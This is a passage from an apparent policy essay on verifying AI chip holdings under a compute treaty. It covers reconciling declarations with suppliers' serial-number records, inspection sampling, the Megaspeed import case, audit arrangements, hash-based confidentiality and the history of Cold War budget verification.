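The company's financial auditor would have little reason to ask about the $21.7 million, even though it would buy 504 B300s. As a rule of thumb, the materiality threshold is 5 percent of pre-tax income, or $200 million if that income is $4 billion.

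The treaty body then draws up a balance for the B300s, using the suppliers' records:

| Item | B300s |
|---|---|
| Last year's verified declaration | 12,000 |
| Shipped by suppliers during the year | + 20,000 |
| Sold to another company, which declared them | − 800 |
| Expected on December 31 | 31,200 |
| Declared on December 31 | 29,600 |
| Difference | 1,600 |

Because the suppliers reported serial numbers, the company knows exactly which 1,600 chips it has to find.

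- 960 were in transit on December 31. The supplier declares these until the buyer signs for them.
- 128 were faulty and went back to the supplier, whose credit note lists them.
- 504 are running in a building the company rents. Its staff had assumed that the landlord would declare them. They account for the $21.7 million of unexplained "server equipment".
- Eight are in a single server in a test laboratory. Someone charged it to research expenses, so it has no line in the register.

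The company corrects its declaration to 30,112 B300s, and the difference falls to zero. The dollar comparison could have led to the 504 chips in the rented building, but only the shipping records could have led to the server in the laboratory. That server cost $344,000, which is almost nothing to a company of this size. But its eight B300s are equivalent to 20 H100s, more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites.

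If the company had been unable to find the 504 chips, the treaty body would have reported 1,260 H100-equivalents as unaccounted for. An honest company would probably make several such mistakes a year, so an agreement would need a way to correct them without a penalty. The first year's balance would have no earlier declaration to start from, so it would have to include everything suppliers had shipped since the oldest relevant chips came out.

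### Checking the hardware

The corrected declaration covers 6,264 servers, assuming eight chips in each. If someone had moved 63 of them to a secret site and left dummies in their place, inspectors using the IAEA's sampling formula would have to check 291 servers for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. If there were only two dummies, they would have to check about 4,860 servers, more than three-quarters of the total, for the same chance. Sampling is therefore practical for finding a missing cluster, but not for enforcing a limit of 16 chips, or two servers.

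A low fixed sampling rate would do worse. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing perhaps one in 1,000 newly made chips. Testing at that rate would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, and about a 40 percent chance of catching at least one of 504 bad chips.

Inspectors can't rely on serial-number stickers. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that smugglers shipped real servers to China and put non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial numbers in their place. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming in advance who will attend and testing whether the equipment works. A stronger check is to power on a chip and verify its identity using the cryptographic key built into it.

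They also suggest asking owners to send specific chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A treaty body could ask for chips to be sent to its own offices. The disruption should be small, since data centers replace faulty chips anyway. One American computing center with 1,056 GPUs replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year.

To find undeclared chips, inspectors would also have to choose racks on the data center floor and look them up in the declaration.

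### Megaspeed's imports

The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is about whether its chips are where they should be. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, cites customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia showing that the company imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg found that the imports did not match the company's data centers but found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said at the time that its inspections had accounted for all the chips.

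Later reporting made Nvidia's assurance less convincing. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's finding that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. Nvidia had also told officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing equipment there, but it did not say how many chips it found.

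Malaysian records also list 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips arriving in November 2025. Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has since sent it only parts and replacements, with the US government's permission.

If server makers had reported serial numbers to one body, that body could have determined how many chips Megaspeed bought without relying on Nvidia's count. A site-by-site declaration would also have required Megaspeed to disclose where the chips were. According to Crypto News Navigator, a 2024 presentation to investors gave the location of the company's largest cluster only as "a specific area".

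Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, but its imports through November 2025 were worth about 800 times that. An auditor following the payments would have had to find out who financed the chips, and a lender or investor might have had a list of the chips.

American investigators have had access to some of this evidence. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June its agents visited the company with Singaporean police, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). The statement, published 17 months after the visit, doesn't include the number of chips the agents expected or found. The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe* reports that prosecutors have since subpoenaed Nvidia.

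The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026, according to *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* (Bonifacic, 2026). *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the department cited a "significant risk" that the company was or would become involved in diverting chips. The department was judging risk, and the public still has no official count of missing chips.

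Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The case needs a census, but this one would be more convincing if Megaspeed had not chosen the firm leading it.

### What the auditor would sign

A compute declaration isn't a financial statement, so the ordinary audit opinion doesn't cover it. Accountants check other kinds of claims through attestation engagements, and two types could be used for a compute declaration.

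In an examination, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give an opinion on whether the declaration is correct in all material respects. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the parties choose the tests in advance, and the accountant reports the results without an opinion. One test might be to select 291 servers at random, compare their serial numbers with the declaration and list every mismatch.

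Agreed-upon procedures would probably work better at first, because a treaty body needs a list of mismatches more than an overall opinion. The accountant reports every exception unless the parties have agreed on a minimum size. However, a company that wanted to cheat could read the list of tests, and the accountant has no duty to look beyond it. Once companies had a few years' experience of making declarations, the treaty could add an examination, which would require the accountant to follow up anything suspicious.

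An examination would need a threshold for material errors, stated as a number of chips. In the European Union's carbon market, accredited verifiers already check factories' emissions in tonnes, and errors count as material above 5 percent, or 2 percent for the largest emitters. But a percentage threshold would be too loose for hyperscalers, because 2 percent of Google's estimated 5 million H100-equivalents is 100,000.

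A fixed threshold would be better, but no auditor could honestly promise to find 16 missing chips among millions. The audit opinion might instead use a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents and list any smaller differences the auditor happened to find.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose that developers itemize the computing power used to build a model, show the calculation behind each figure, and justify every estimate or exemption. The report supporting a declaration of chips could follow the same format. For example, a company that left out 300 chips as broken would have to explain how it knew they were broken.

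### Who would hire the auditor

Companies normally choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to upset them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose the firms that audited their pollution, suggests that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers randomly assigned auditors to about half of 473 plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than those chosen by the other plants to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of who paid.

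A treaty body could copy the arrangement by charging declaring companies a fee, assigning accredited firms at random and repeating some of their counts. Avellar and Grunewald suggest accredited outside auditors for export controls too, but no accreditation system exists yet. The company's existing auditor could still confirm that the register adds up to the audited total, because it already knows the books.

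Random assignment wouldn't stop governments from pressuring auditors. An American firm might be under a secret directive, and Chinese authorities can restrict access to audit papers. Auditors from the company's own country could do the paperwork, but the other side's inspectors should choose the sample and attend the count.

American AI companies have recently promised to hire outside auditors, but those auditors have no reported mandate to check compute holdings. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The promise implements the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and could cover chip records. But Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, three of the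 five American hyperscalers, are not among the six.

### Protecting commercial secrets

Competitors who saw a full register would learn which chips a company prefers, what it pays for them and where it is expanding. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and count this among the drawbacks of their treaty.

Dividing the work between the auditor and the treaty body would keep prices private, since only the auditor needs to see them. The treaty body could receive the chip list and a signed statement that the register matches the audited total. In the worked example, the auditor would tell the treaty body that equipment worth up to 504 B300s had no proper description, without disclosing the company's costs.

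The company could also keep most of the chip list private by using a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character of the text changes the fingerprint.

1. The company adds a random string to each server's entry, so that nobody can work out the entry by guessing, and computes its fingerprint.
2. It gives the treaty body all 6,264 fingerprints but keeps the entries.
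3. Inspectors choose 291 fingerprints at random.
4. The company reveals those entries and their random strings. The inspectors recompute the fingerprints to confirm that nothing has changed, then go to see the servers.

The inspectors would read less than 5 percent of the list, and the company couldn't rewrite an entry after learning that they had chosen it. The method doesn't stop a company from leaving chips off the list. Matching the list to suppliers' shipments would also require someone to see all the serial numbers, perhaps a small team working on computers that can't connect to the internet.

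### The attempt to limit military budgets

Governments have tried before to limit arms by limiting military spending. In September 1973 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 percent and give a tenth of the savings to developing countries. The General Assembly adopted the proposal in December, although China voted against it and the United States, Britain and France abstained. Nobody could check whether a country had cut its budget. The Soviet Union published a single figure for defense, about 18 billion roubles.

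UN experts spent the next decade on the problem. In 1976 they proposed a standard table, with rows for costs such as pay, weapons purchases and research, and columns for land, naval and air forces. After a trial with volunteer countries, the General Assembly adopted a version in 1980. Most countries that filled it in were Western or neutral, and the Soviet Union didn't do so until 1990.

In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet defense budget was 77.3 billion roubles, nearly four times the 20.2 billion previously published. The old figure had excluded weapons purchases and military research, which were recorded under other headings. A country that reported this way could have cut its published budget by 10 percent while buying more missiles.

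Prices were just as difficult, because Soviet planners set the price of a tank and the rouble had no market exchange rate. Even a complete Soviet budget would have been hard to compare with an American one. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending in roubles, mainly because it had underestimated what weapons cost. It hardly changed its estimate of the number of Soviet weapons. UN experts were still working on price indexes for military goods in 1985.

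No treaty to cut military budgets followed, partly because Western governments regarded the 1973 proposal as propaganda. But the arms treaties that later succeeded were based on counts of weapons. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles listed missiles and launchers by site, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery and aircraft.

A cap on AI spending would have the same difficulty with prices, because a dollar buys far more computing power when spent on TPUs than on Nvidia chips. The reconciliation procedure largely avoids this problem because it compares a company's dollar figures only with its own audited total, never with another country's figures. A company could still hide hardware under another accounting heading, like the server in the test laboratory, so the procedure also needs suppliers' records.

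### Would companies reshape their accounts?

Once accounts became treaty evidence, companies would have a reason to change how they kept them. They could list thousands of servers as a single entry in the asset register, move chips into a financing vehicle or record more hardware as research expenses. Some of these changes would be legal. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson on the general problem: "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes."

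The widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese AI model, left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. The figure could be accurate for the costs it covered and still make the whole project look much cheaper than it was.

This objection is strong against estimates of chip numbers from published totals, because they depend on stable ratios, such as the share of capex that goes to servers, and a company could shift those ratios deliberately. The objection is weaker against a list of serial numbers, because moving a chip to another accounting heading doesn't remove it from the supplier's shipping record. The treaty could also require the register to have one line per server, whatever accounting standards allow.

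Older records are harder to reshape, so companies could hand over digital fingerprints of their asset registers when negotiations began, before anyone knew the final rules. This would protect the evidence about existing chips, but that evidence would become less useful within a few years as new chips replaced the old ones.

Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and computing power, partly so that each can expose errors or fraud in the other. Comparing dollar amounts with chip counts could likewise reveal errors or fraud in either.

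If companies began choosing accounting methods to please or mislead a treaty body, their published accounts would also become less useful to investors. The declaration should therefore probably be a separate document that reconciles to the accounts, without changing the accounting rules.

### Would the more open side give away more?

The same procedure would produce better evidence about American companies than about Chinese ones. ByteDance, for example, has no published accounts to compare with a declaration. American negotiators could reasonably object that China would learn exactly what Google has while the United States received figures it couldn't check. American violations would also be more likely to be detected.

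Hyperscalers' spending, leases and many of their largest sites are already public, so China would learn less from a confidential declaration than the objection suggests. A declaration from ByteDance, by contrast, would be almost entirely new information, so Chinese officials might complain that they were giving more away.

A company whose accounts provided weak evidence could make up for some of the difference by accepting a larger sample for physical inspection. In the worked example, raising the chance of detection from 95 to 99 percent would mean checking 442 servers instead of 291, which isn't a large burden. The two sides could also exchange declarations in stages, starting with fingerprints and national totals, and reveal site details only if both had kept to the previous stage.

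Neither measure would help with chips at an undeclared site. A Chinese company working with its government could hide such a site more easily than an American company acting alone, so the United States would have to rely more on intelligence and on the right to inspect suspicious buildings at short notice. Scher and colleagues include such inspections in their draft. The Soviet Union had long dismissed intrusive inspection as spying, but it accepted short-notice visits to declared missile sites in the 1987 treaty.
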